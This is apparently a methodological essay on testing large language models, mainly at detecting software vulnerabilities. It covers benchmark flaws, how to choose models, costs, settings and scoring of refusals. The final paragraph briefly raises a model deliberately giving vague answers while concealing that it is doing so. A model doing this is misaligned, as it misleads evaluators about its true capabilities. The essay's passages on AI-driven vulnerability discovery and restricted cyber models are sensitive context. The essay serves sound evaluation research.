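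The beliefs that LLMs are "unreliable" and "insensitive" rest on much of the same evidence. Li and colleagues trace both to PrimeVul and VulnLLMEval, among other studies, so the same low scores were counted twice. Another source for "unreliable" is the SecLLMHolmes benchmark, in which GPT-4 judged two of 15 real pairs correctly (13%).

The belief in a plateau matters most here because, if size makes no difference, results from a 7-billion-parameter model seem to apply to much larger ones. Part of the evidence for it covers too narrow a range of models. Yin and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, found F1 scores between 0.084 and 0.128 for models of 6.7 to 34 billion parameters. Those models differ in size by a factor of five, and all of them were weak at the task, so their scores can't show how a much larger or better-trained model would perform.

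The other two studies cited for the plateau included large models, so one can't dismiss it as a result of testing small ones. Steenhoek and colleagues tested models from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4 Turbo, and all of them had balanced accuracies between 50% and 55%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing gives 50%. Khare and colleagues found F1 scores of around 0.6 on real C and C++ code for models from 1.5 billion parameters up to GPT-4, and the smallest model scored higher than GPT-4.

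These results have two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have been no better than a tiny model at spotting vulnerabilities, or the test may have given no model enough information to do well, so that ability made no difference to the score. F1 doesn't show which model is better either, since a weak model can match a strong one by calling nearly everything vulnerable.

The PrimeVul result later lost its qualifiers. Ding and colleagues wrote about "existing models" in 2024, but in October 2026 *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used the present tense to say that language models, including large general-purpose ones, "rarely judge both versions of a pair correctly". Liu and Gao are careful researchers, and they use the sentence only to introduce a different question, which is probably how most such claims survive.

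### Giving the models more code

Li and colleagues argue that all three beliefs come from tests that leave out the surrounding code. In one of their examples, a function calls a helper to allocate memory and then uses that memory. GPT-4o was given only the patched function, and it reasonably warned that the helper might fail and return nothing, which would make the next step unsafe. But the helper's code, which GPT-4o wasn't given, shuts the program down if the allocation fails, so the problem can't occur. An ordinary test would count the warning as a false alarm and a failure of the model.

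They therefore built a dataset of 2,000 pairs in which each function came with the functions it calls, the functions those call in turn, and the relevant type definitions and global variables. This came to about 13,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) on average, compared with about 1,600 for the function-level code. They also asked the model to explain its answer and had GPT-4o check whether the explanation named the actual flaw.

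The main experiment used 400 of the pairs and 13 models. These were OpenAI's o3-mini, whose size is not public, and models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families with 7 to 671 billion parameters. When the models were given only the function, the results resembled earlier findings. Most models had an accuracy of 50% to 55%, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

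With the new setup, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and judged 37% of the pairs correctly, while smaller models reached about 60% accuracy. Precision was close to 80% for both DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the largest models in the study. Larger models now did clearly better than smaller ones in four of the ten categories of vulnerability, but size made no significant difference in the other six.

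The experiment is good evidence against the plateau, at least for common kinds of flaw. It is weaker evidence that missing code alone caused the old scores, because Li and colleagues changed other things too. Their prompts described the type of weakness to look for and marked the lines to examine. They also didn't penalize a false alarm on patched code if the model had reported something other than the original flaw. But they scored answers on the vulnerable version more strictly than usual, counting a correct "vulnerable" with the wrong explanation as a miss. They ran an intermediate condition with the extra code and ordinary scoring, but the headline comparison doesn't include it.

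Comparing the 37% with the 25% expected from coin flips is also questionable. This test requires an explanation of the flaw, so someone guessing by coin flip would score close to zero.

The hints made the task easier than it would be in practice, because Li and colleagues knew where each flaw was and chose the extra code accordingly. A developer with a million lines of code and no idea where to look couldn't do that. Even with this help, the best models found only about half of the flaws (a recall of about 50%).

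### Separating the causes of low scores

Missing code is a limit of the test, not of the model. Ding and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, writing that even a human may be unable to answer a question about a single function, because the answer often depends on what the rest of the program does. They nevertheless drew a conclusion about the models in their abstract.

Truncated input is a related problem, in which the researcher supplies the code but the model can't take it all in. Some older code models read at most 512 tokens, perhaps a few dozen lines, and software cuts off the rest. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection that Evertz and colleagues reviewed in *Chasing Shadows*, eight used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or less. They also found that about half of the vulnerable functions in three popular datasets are longer than that. In one real case, the line that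 causes the flaw comes after the cut, so the model could not have found it.

The same datasets also contain wrong labels. Most dataset builders label the old version of every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable. Developers often tidy up other code at the same time, so many of those functions were never vulnerable. Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions by hand and found that only 24% of the "vulnerable" functions in the widely used Devign dataset were labelled correctly. The table below shows their figures alongside the lengths from *Chasing Shadows*. Ding and colleagues took the label figure for DiverseVul from earlier work, and the two figures for PrimeVul are for its two labelling methods.

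| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that are correct | Functions over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 86% and 92% | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

A perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 24% on Devign, because it would rightly clear the other 76%. But bad data can also make a model look better than it is. StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68% on Big-Vul, another dataset with poor labels, in which 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training examples. The same trained model had an F1 of 3% on PrimeVul. Retraining on PrimeVul brought it up to only 18%. (Part of the drop has nothing to do with labels. Vulnerable functions are much rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 for any detector that raises false alarms.)

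Wrong labels can't explain GPT-4's poor result on PrimeVul, where most labels are right. Truncation is also an unlikely explanation, since it mainly affects small, old models. Evertz and colleagues counted how many functions exceed the models' input limits but did not measure how much this lowers scores. In VulnLLMEval, some code blocks were over 3,500 lines long, far beyond Llama 3's limit of 8,192 tokens, yet Zibaeirad and Vieira found no clear relation between length and accuracy. GPT-4's poor result is therefore due to some mix of missing code and GPT-4's own weakness.

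To isolate the effect of the model, a researcher has to give different models the same code, prompt and scoring. Ding and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not for their small models, which had extra training and no comparable prompt. Zibaeirad and Vieira did it for Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both had a precision of about 50%, which is weak evidence about the effect of size if the test was too hard for both. The experiment by Li and colleagues is the most informative of these because it compared the same 13 models with and without the surrounding code. The choice of model made little difference without the surrounding code and a clear difference with it.

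Weak models and missing code are not entirely separate causes, because extra code helps only a model that can use it. When Gao and colleagues added related functions to part of their real-world test in 2023, the scores hardly changed. On the contest programs, GPT-3.5 got worse when it saw more functions, while GPT-4 did about as well as before. A researcher who tried adding context in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that missing context wasn't the problem, though the same experiment with DeepSeek-R1 would probably have suggested that it was.

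### Evidence from 2026

Studies that test only small models remain common. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) describes its ten models as "the most recent LLMs". All ten are open-weight models with 6.7 to 22 billion parameters, and the newest dates from January 2025, a year before the paper. The experiments ran on a single rented graphics processor, which probably explains the models' sizes. One aim was to see whether open models could replace commercial ones, but the study tested no commercial models.

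In the main result, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 93% at detecting vulnerabilities after extra training. But the data came from Big-Vul, a dataset on which StarCoder2 had also scored well before it failed on PrimeVul. Until someone repeats the test on cleaner data, the 93% deserves at least as much suspicion as the low scores from 2024.

*SecCodePRM* (2026) reports more mixed results for incomplete code. Smaller general-purpose models such as Gemma 3 12B had low F1 scores. GPT-oss-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, raised fewer false alarms but still missed many flaws. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained specifically for code security did best.

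The most substantial recent negative result comes from Liu and Gao. They studied how LLMs check code with the help of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it and reports possible faults. These analysers make mistakes, so a good auditor should notice when a report is wrong. Liu and Gao tested eleven model configurations from four vendors on 916 pairs from PrimeVul, for a total of 16,572 audits, and varied only the analyser's notes. Some notes were true, while others falsely claimed that a missing safety check existed or that an existing one was missing.

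True notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. False assurances cut the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's chat model detected by 11 points, and the loss was between 13 and 19 points for four of the seven models that Liu and Gao added later. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not work reliably. Checking each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was half as large and not statistically significant.

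This study has a much better basis for a general statement than the ones from 2024. It covers several vendors, and Liu and Gao predicted the pattern before testing it on seven new models. They acknowledge that all the code was C or C++ and that the models saw each function in isolation. The study shows a weakness in how these models treat evidence from a tool. Liu and Gao don't claim that the models can't find vulnerabilities, and the results wouldn't support that claim.

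In a small trial in the same paper, a newer model, DeepSeek's chat model, judged 10 of 30 PrimeVul pairs correctly (33%) with plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4 in 2024. With only 30 pairs, the true rate could be from about 19% to 51%, so the model is probably better than GPT-4 but may be no better than random guessing. PrimeVul has also been public since March 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. Evertz and colleagues looked for signs of this in seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each model to complete 100 functions and 100 developers' notes from the dataset and found no matches, but models released later would need to be checked separately.

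All of these tests use prepared questions, and evidence from actual software looks very different. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities autonomously. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. Epoch AI counted new entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos.

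The count doesn't show who or what found each flaw. Some organisations may have searched harder because they feared that attackers would soon have similar models, and some may have published a backlog all at once. The count also excludes false reports that people had to read and discard, so it doesn't measure precision. Still, a jump of this size two months after the announcement is hard to explain unless the models contributed substantially. Epoch AI interprets it as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, which seems right.

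A model can score low on isolated functions and still find thousands of real vulnerabilities. A team searching its own software can give the model the whole project, have an engineer check its findings, and accept some false alarms if the real flaws are serious enough. The paired test withholds the rest of the project and gives no credit for a pair if the model raises a false alarm on the patched version. A good score on this test would be impressive, but a model that scores badly could still be useful under better conditions.

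### Claims that survive

"LLMs cannot find vulnerabilities" was already false in 2023, when GPT-4 found them in contest programs. "LLMs are poor at finding vulnerabilities" is too vague to test, but the experiments do support some narrower claims:

- In early 2024, GPT-4 could correctly judge both versions in only about one PrimeVul pair in eight when it saw a single function at a time.
- Ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, could not tell vulnerable Linux kernel code from patched code with the prompts in VulnLLMEval.
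- Yes-or-no questions about isolated functions separated strong models from weak ones badly, at least up to DeepSeek-R1. A flat line on such a test is not evidence that better models won't help.
- DeepSeek-R1 still missed about half of the flaws in early 2025, even with the relevant code and a description of what to look for.
- Several models in use in 2026 miss more vulnerabilities in isolated C and C++ functions when an analysis tool wrongly assures them that a safety check is there.

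Evidence from June 2026 indicates that organisations with access to a frontier model have probably used it to find many serious vulnerabilities in real software. This conclusion doesn't extend to the small open-weight models used in most of the published tests.

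## Choosing which models to test

A team is less likely to draw conclusions its models can't support if it first writes down the conclusion it expects to draw, then picks the models most likely to prove it wrong. Many teams instead test whichever models they already have and decide what to conclude after seeing the scores.

### From the conclusion to a list of models

The conclusion has to name a set of models that a reader could look up. "Current LLMs cannot do T" might mean that no model on public sale can do it, or no open-weight model, or no model that runs on an ordinary laptop, and each claim needs a different test. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, which calls this choice the "declared capability frame" and offers three options, frontier, deployment and tier-specific. A paper that tests only GPT-5.4 mini fails this item if it claims to describe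 the frontier, but passes if it claims to describe models in everyday deployment.

Which models a study should test depends on its claim. If the claim is that LLMs cannot do something, the strongest models matter most, because a success by any one of them refutes it. Testing five more weak models would add almost no support. If the claim is that LLMs can do something reliably, such as summarise patient records, the study should include the weakest models that a hospital might plausibly install. If the claim is that size makes no difference, the study should include models from both ends of the size range.

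The word "current" also needs a date. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. A panel chosen on 8 November would have been out of date ten days later. No study can keep up with releases at that pace, and it doesn't need to. The team can check the rankings shortly before the main run and give the date of that check in the conclusion. A second check before submission is worthwhile, because the team can still run a much stronger new model on part of the test.

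Finally, the team should write down why it chose each model. VERSIO-AI asks for the provider's exact identifier for the model, the dates of testing, and the reason for choosing that tier of the family. The team should ideally record its reasons before it sees any scores, when it doesn't yet know which models will contradict a neat conclusion.

Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands. A differentiated replication study on LLMs*, published their selection rules in the plan for an experiment. They wanted to find out whether LLMs really repair security flaws or just recall the human fixes from their training data. They had three rules:

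- Include a model that earlier studies had tested. The best performer in those studies was OpenAI's Codex, which was no longer available, so they took GPT-3.5, which a later study had already used in its place.
- Include the best proprietary model and the best open model on a public leaderboard, LiveBench.
- Include versions of these models from before the benchmark came out, since those could not have learned its answers.

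In spring 2025, Camporese and Massacci used the leaderboard rule to select OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter model. The second choice is debatable because DeepSeek made that model by training a smaller one on the output of its full-sized R1, which anyone could also download. Readers can raise this objection only because Camporese and Massacci explained how they chose their models.

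### A panel for "current LLMs cannot do T"

Suppose a team wants to claim in late November 2026 that current LLMs cannot do T, where "current" means on sale to the public. This panel would give the claim a fair chance of failing:

| Models | Reason for including them |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon | Strongest public models from three developers |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | A lower tier, beside Astra |
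| Kimi K3 | One of the strongest open-weight models |
| Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Three sizes of one family, and a link to earlier studies |

The top model in a general ranking isn't the best at everything, so testing it alone may not be enough. In November, Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But in Anthropic's own results, which TecAdmin reports, Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

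General rankings are also too imprecise to identify a single best model. In an Epoch AI table that runs into August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 161.1 and 162.5, each with a margin of about three points either way, so their order could easily be different. If the team tests the best model from each of several developers, it doesn't have to guess which one is best at T.

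It helps to record the reasons for choosing each model, as the choice from Google shows. Google sells several Gemini 4 models, and readers can't tell from the names whether Carbon is the top one. One sentence giving its place on the index is enough to make this clear.

GPT-6.2 Sol is included because many people will use the cheaper model. If Astra can do T and Sol can't, the claim that current LLMs can't do T is false, but the result is still useful to someone choosing between the two. A lower-tier model isn't necessarily weak. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports OpenAI's claim that, on a programming benchmark, Sol came within half a point of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of two months earlier, at about a fifth of the cost.

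For the size series, the models should differ in size and as little else as possible, and they should cover a wide range of ability. The three Llama 3.1 models span about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Qwen2.5-Coder suits a programming task better, with six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and scores from 87.3 to 119.2, though the smallest model's score is very uncertain, with a range of 63 to 99. The three tiers of GPT-5.6 would make a poor series because OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes and their scores are within five points of each other. Even the largest Llama is more than 30 points below the 2026 frontier, so a size series can't replace the flagship models, and its trend may not carry over to larger models.

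Testing the Llama models also allows comparison with earlier work. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions in *VulnLLMEval*, so researchers who get very different scores from the same models on the same task know that their test differs from the earlier one. In a field where most papers used GPT-4o, that model would be better for comparison for as long as OpenAI sells it.

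An older model can also help detect memorised answers, but only if it is older than the data. Camporese and Massacci point out that GPT-4o mini is older than the PrimeVul conference paper but newer than the public dataset, so its training data could have included the answers.

If all eight models fail, the team has good evidence that the leading public models of November 2026 could not do T in this set-up. The evidence is still incomplete, since the list omits models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. There is no fixed number of models to test, but Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that a future audit could grade general claims on four things: how many models the authors tested, how varied the families were, how close the models were to the frontier, and which frame the authors declared. A team that can test only three models should keep the three flagships, because a "cannot" claim depends mainly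 on them.

### A smaller panel for a laptop

A team has far fewer models to test if its conclusion is only about models that run on a laptop. It might define a laptop as a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model compressed to four bits per parameter, a common level, takes up about half a gigabyte per billion parameters. A 35-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 18 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text it is processing. The team would not need to test Kimi K3, Llama 3.1 405B or any of the commercial models.

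Four models could be enough:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 145.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 142.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 136.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta), as the link to earlier studies | July 2024 | 115.4 |

These scores also come from Epoch AI's table, and a team starting in November would have to check for newer releases. A compressed copy may score lower than the published result, so the team should test the copy that people would run.

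Models that can run on a laptop vary widely in capability. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scores about 30 points above Llama 3.1 8B and about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 (144.4), Anthropic's largest model of August 2025. Tuning for benchmarks may account for some of the difference, but testing only Llama 3.1 8B in late 2026 gives little evidence of what models on a laptop can do.

One flagship model is worth including as a check on the test, even though the claim doesn't cover it. If Fable 5.2 passes and the laptop models fail, the task is clearly possible. If Fable 5.2 fails too, the questions may be faulty or lack necessary information, as happened with isolated functions in vulnerability detection.

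### What the tests cost

Developers charge for each token a model reads and, at a higher rate, for each token it writes. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the team asks each one three times, and the average exchange uses 3,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. The model then reads 9 million tokens and writes 6 million. At $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, the test costs 9 × $4 + 6 × $20 = $156.

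The table gives the cost of the same test at several list prices. Most of the prices come from TecAdmin, which took them from the developers' own pages, and Hardwareluxx gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) is the source for the price of GPT-6 Luna, which is from September.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the test |
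|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $78 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from December 2026 | $4 / $20 | $156 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, batch price | $4 / $20 | $156 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, standard price | $8 / $40 | $312 |

Testing the four commercial models in the panel for current LLMs would cost $858 at standard prices, plus the cost of running the open-weight models. The batch price is for jobs that can wait for their results, as evaluations usually can. Prices also change quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon cost half as much until the end of November, and GPT-6.2 Astra was 20% cheaper than the two-month-old model it replaced.

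The estimate of 2,000 output tokens may be too low for a model that reasons before it answers, because developers normally bill reasoning as output. Fable 5.2 always reasons, and if it wrote 10,000 tokens per question, the test would cost $1,272 at the standard price. The team could measure the actual output length with a 20-question pilot before committing its budget.

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, can cost far more. For example, an agent might take 100 steps to fix a bug in a program. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, half written by the model and half returned by its tools, and the model rereads the whole record at every step, it would read about 5 million tokens in total and write 50,000. At Astra's standard price, one attempt would cost about $42, roughly 400 times the cost of one question in the simpler test. A hundred tasks with three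 attempts each would cost about $12,600.

Caching can greatly reduce this cost, because the developer stores text the model has already processed and charges less for reading it again. Hardwareluxx lists Astra's cached input at $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. If nearly all the repeated reading is billed at that price, an attempt costs about $5 and the whole test about $1,400. These examples are invented, but they show why "frontier models are too expensive" is a weak excuse for a study with short questions and can be a good one for a study of agents.

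### Testing in stages

A team can save money by using a cheap model for development, because most of its mistakes, such as faulty questions and scoring errors, tend to turn up in early runs. Trying 20 versions of a prompt on 200 practice questions would take 4,000 calls, which would cost about $5 with GPT-6 Luna and over $400 with Astra. The final test should not include the practice questions, because the chosen prompt will suit them unusually well. The team should also try that prompt on the flagship before the main run, because a prompt that suits a small model may not suit a large one.

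After that, the team runs the cheaper models on the full test and the flagship on a random subset. The subset has to be random because if the team gives the flagship only the questions that the small model got wrong, it will be testing the flagship on an unusually hard set.

A score from a subset is less certain. Camporese and Massacci planned to have two people check a sample of repairs by hand and calculated that they needed 96 repairs for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of successes and n is the number of items. It is widest when p is one half, so researchers use that value when they don't know p in advance.

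| Questions in the subset | Margin at a score of 50% | Highest plausible success rate after no successes | Cost at $8 / $40, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | ±10.0 points | 3.1% | $30 |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | 1.5% | $62 |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 0.7% | $125 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 0.3% | $312 |

The third column matters for claims that a model cannot do something. If a model solves none of 96 questions, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 96 about one time in 20. That rate is too low for tax advice, but it might be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

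If a team runs each question in a 96-question subset three times, the sample size is still 96. The repeats show how much the model's answers vary, but they don't add any new questions from all those the team could have asked.

It helps to shuffle all the questions once and give the flagship the first 200. If the result is too uncertain to settle the claim, the team can continue with the next 200. It should decide beforehand how much uncertainty is too much, because stopping as soon as it likes the score would bias the result.

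Testing on a subset of the questions saves little in model fees when the questions are short. A subset of 200 saves $250 on a flagship, and many teams would do better to spend that money and run the full set. The saving matters much more for agent tasks and for answers that people have to mark. At two minutes each, 3,000 answers from one model take 100 hours to mark, and eight models' answers would take 800. In vulnerability repair, the benchmarks are often too small for a subset to save anything. Those that Camporese and Massacci use have only 50 to 100 flaws, so it makes sense to run every model on every flaw.

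Testing many combinations of settings also adds to the cost. Camporese and Massacci planned four prompts and, for the two that point to the faulty line, six versions that point to the wrong line. If running every combination proved too expensive, they would use a Taguchi design, which runs a balanced selection of them. This lets a team keep its strongest models and run fewer variations on each.

A staged design must not stop after the small models fail. Deciding that a flagship isn't worth paying for because the small model scored zero assumes that the flagship would fail too, which is what the study is supposed to find out.

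### The case for small and open models

Price is one good reason for researchers to use models they can download. The strongest is probably that they can archive an open-weight model's parameters and run it again in ten years, whereas companies withdraw commercial models. Codex was the best model in two studies of vulnerability repair, and nobody can now repeat those experiments with it. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin. If a team tests it for three months and a journal takes another six to publish the results, other researchers may have only about three months to check them.

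Privacy is another reason to test local models. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company, and a firm may not want to share its source code. Researchers can test a local model on the real records and flagship models on invented records of the same kind, though the invented ones may be easier.

Some research also requires access to a model's internal calculations. Nobody outside the company can examine those of GPT-6.2 Astra or use them to design an attack. Studies of small models are also appropriate when users will run a small model on their own machines.

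These are mostly arguments for open models, but researchers sometimes treat them as arguments for small ones. For example, anyone can archive the parameters of a large open-weight model too. Working with a model's internals does somewhat limit how large the model can be, because studying or retraining a model takes more memory than running it. Only local use on ordinary hardware requires a small model.

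The best open-weight models are now close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap changes when either side releases a new model. In April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to nearly 8.

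A study that uses only the best open-weight model starts with a gap of about 8 points. That is less than the 10.45 points of the median paper in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, but more than the 3.52 of the papers that gave a test date. Using a small, old model widens the gap much further. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 and 42 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. Needing an open model therefore explains only a small part of the gap in a study that used one with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

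University labs that can't run the largest open-weight models on their own computers can pay a hosting company to run them. Epoch's table includes results obtained this way for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, through Fireworks, and for GLM-4.7, through Together. The data still goes to an outside company, so the privacy problem remains. But the team won't lose access if a host withdraws a model, since it can keep a copy of the parameters or move to another host.

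The four-month lag also comes from a general index, and open models may be further behind on a particular task. A study that tests only open-weight models can therefore support claims only about open-weight models. A team that wants to make a broader claim should add at least one closed flagship model, which costs a few hundred dollars if the questions are short.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

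Researchers sometimes cannot get access to the strongest model at any price. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some business customers through a security product. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Other systems are not on sale. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased" and gives it no score.

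How much the difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 matters depends on the task. For a study of tax law, Fable 5.2 should be as good as Mythos 5.2, because they differ on other subjects. For a study of software vulnerabilities, Fable 5.2, the public version, may refuse some requests or hold back, and could score well below the version approved customers get. The size of that gap isn't public. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 in an internal test, but Opus 5.5 is a different model, so this doesn't show how much the safeguards lower Fable 5.2's score.

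Gringras and Salahshoor count only public models as the frontier. This is a sensible standard for judging researchers, who can't test models they don't have access to, but it is less suitable for describing what LLMs can do. Suppose a team finds that no public model can discover serious flaws in a web browser. According to PYMNTS, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. If that report is right, the team would be wrong to conclude that no LLM can do this, even if its finding about public models is correct.

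A team in this position can apply for access or work with an organisation that already has it. If neither works, it should limit its conclusion to public models and mention what developers report about the restricted ones. A company's reported success rate should be treated with caution, because developers have an interest in impressive results and outsiders often can't check them. But a single real success is enough to disprove a claim that LLMs cannot do something, and some successes are easy to confirm. For example, if Mozilla has confirmed and fixed the Firefox flaws, it no longer matters much that OpenAI counted them.

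## Settings, versions and tools for each model tested

Choosing good models doesn't help much if the team runs the strongest one in a weak configuration. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks using each provider's default settings. GPT-5.1, OpenAI's flagship, averaged 58%, behind GPT-5 mini at 68% and GPT-5 nano at 64%, although it was the newest of the three and cost the most to run. The likely reason is that OpenAI's API runs GPT-5.1 without reasoning unless the user asks for it, while the two smaller models reason by default. The 58% average therefore probably understates what GPT-5.1 can do.

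The ECI gap doesn't reveal this error. The version of the index that Gringras and Salahshoor use takes each model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the reasoning effort. A paper that tests the best public model with reasoning off therefore has a gap of zero, the same as a paper that tests it with reasoning on.

Testing a weak configuration is a fault only if the study draws conclusions about more than that configuration. Patients who type a question into a free chatbot get the default settings, so a study of the advice they receive should use those settings. A study of whether LLMs can diagnose a disease at all should not rely on the defaults.

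### How each setting can produce a false failure

A model with reasoning off has to answer more or less at once, which hurts its performance most on problems with several steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores more than four points higher on Epoch's index with reasoning on. Many models also offer several levels of effort, so "reasoning on" can mean a few lines of working or many pages.

The output limit caps the number of tokens a model may write, and developers generally count reasoning towards it. Suppose a multiple-choice test from 2023 allows 1,000 tokens, which is plenty for a short explanation and the letter of the answer. A reasoning model may use them all on its reasoning and return no answer, which the scoring script marks as wrong. Raising the reasoning effort without raising the limit can therefore lower the score. Fowler and colleagues kept the limits that came with their benchmarks.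 This makes their scores easier to compare with earlier ones, but it may have cut off models that write at length.

Without tools, a model can't look up anything newer than its training data or run a program it has written. If a tax advice test covers this year's rates and the model has no web search, a wrong answer may show only that the training data are old. Agent tests also need a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. If the scaffold drops half of the results, even an excellent model will fail.

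Letting models work over several turns can change which one looks better. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) tested three Claude models on designing molecules, with a program that scored up to 210 proposals. On one of the 23 tasks, finding molecules similar to the asthma drug albuterol, Opus 4.8 scored 0.449 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.136 in single-turn mode, but in multi-turn mode Opus scored 0.355 and Sonnet 0.460. Each figure averages five runs. Sonnet's gain is far too large to be chance, but Opus's drop is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be noise.

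Context length matters because a model can't use code or text that it never receives. In many tests of vulnerability detection, some of the input never reached the model. *Chasing Shadows* reviewed 72 papers, and 24 of them had this problem or probably had it. Current flagship models accept very long inputs, but the software around a model can still shorten them. Some programs for running open-weight models set a much smaller context than the model supports and drop the excess input without warning.

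The prompt format can also be wrong for the model. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers between the turns, and the markers differ between families. An open-weight model that gets another family's markers may ramble or ignore the question. *Chasing Shadows* treats this as one form of prompt sensitivity, which affected or probably affected 23 of the 72 papers. When a team uses one prompt for every model, it has usually developed that prompt on one of them, so it is fairer to spend the same amount of work on a prompt for each.

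Prompt work can also make a model look better than it is. If eight prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and a team tries each one on a different set of 100 questions, the best will score about 57% on average, purely by luck. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it is another reason to keep practice questions out of the final test.

### Refusals, unreadable answers and cut-off answers

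A scoring script normally has two outcomes, right and wrong, and it puts everything it can't read under "wrong". Suppose a model gets 200 questions, with these results:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right | 90 |
| Wrong | 50 |
| Cut off by the output limit | 24 |
| Complete, but the script finds no answer | 20 |
| Refused | 16 |

The script reports 45%. Counting only the 140 questions with a readable answer gives 64%, but that is probably too high, because answers to long, hard questions are the most likely to hit the output limit. The team has to look at the other 60 questions.

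Cut-off answers are the easiest to find. Commercial interfaces return a stop reason with each answer, which shows whether the model finished or hit the length limit. If the model runs on a local machine, the team can compare the length of each answer with the limit. The team can then raise the limit and run the affected questions again.

When the scoring script can't read an answer, someone has to read the text. The script may search for "Answer: B" when the model has written "The correct option is (B)". Scripts also sometimes extract the wrong letter, such as from a sentence rejecting option A, and these errors are harder to notice because the script reports no problem. If the team has stored the full answers, it can correct the script and rescore them all without paying for new runs.

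A refusal can be a polite sentence, a blank answer or an error message from a separate filter. To find out whether a model lacks a skill or only declines to use it, the team can test the same skill in a harmless setting, such as by asking the model to find the flaw in a classroom exercise instead of a named product. If the model succeeds, it has at least some of the skill, though it might still fail the harder question it refused. A model can also give a deliberately vague answer without saying so, and no simple check catches this reliably.

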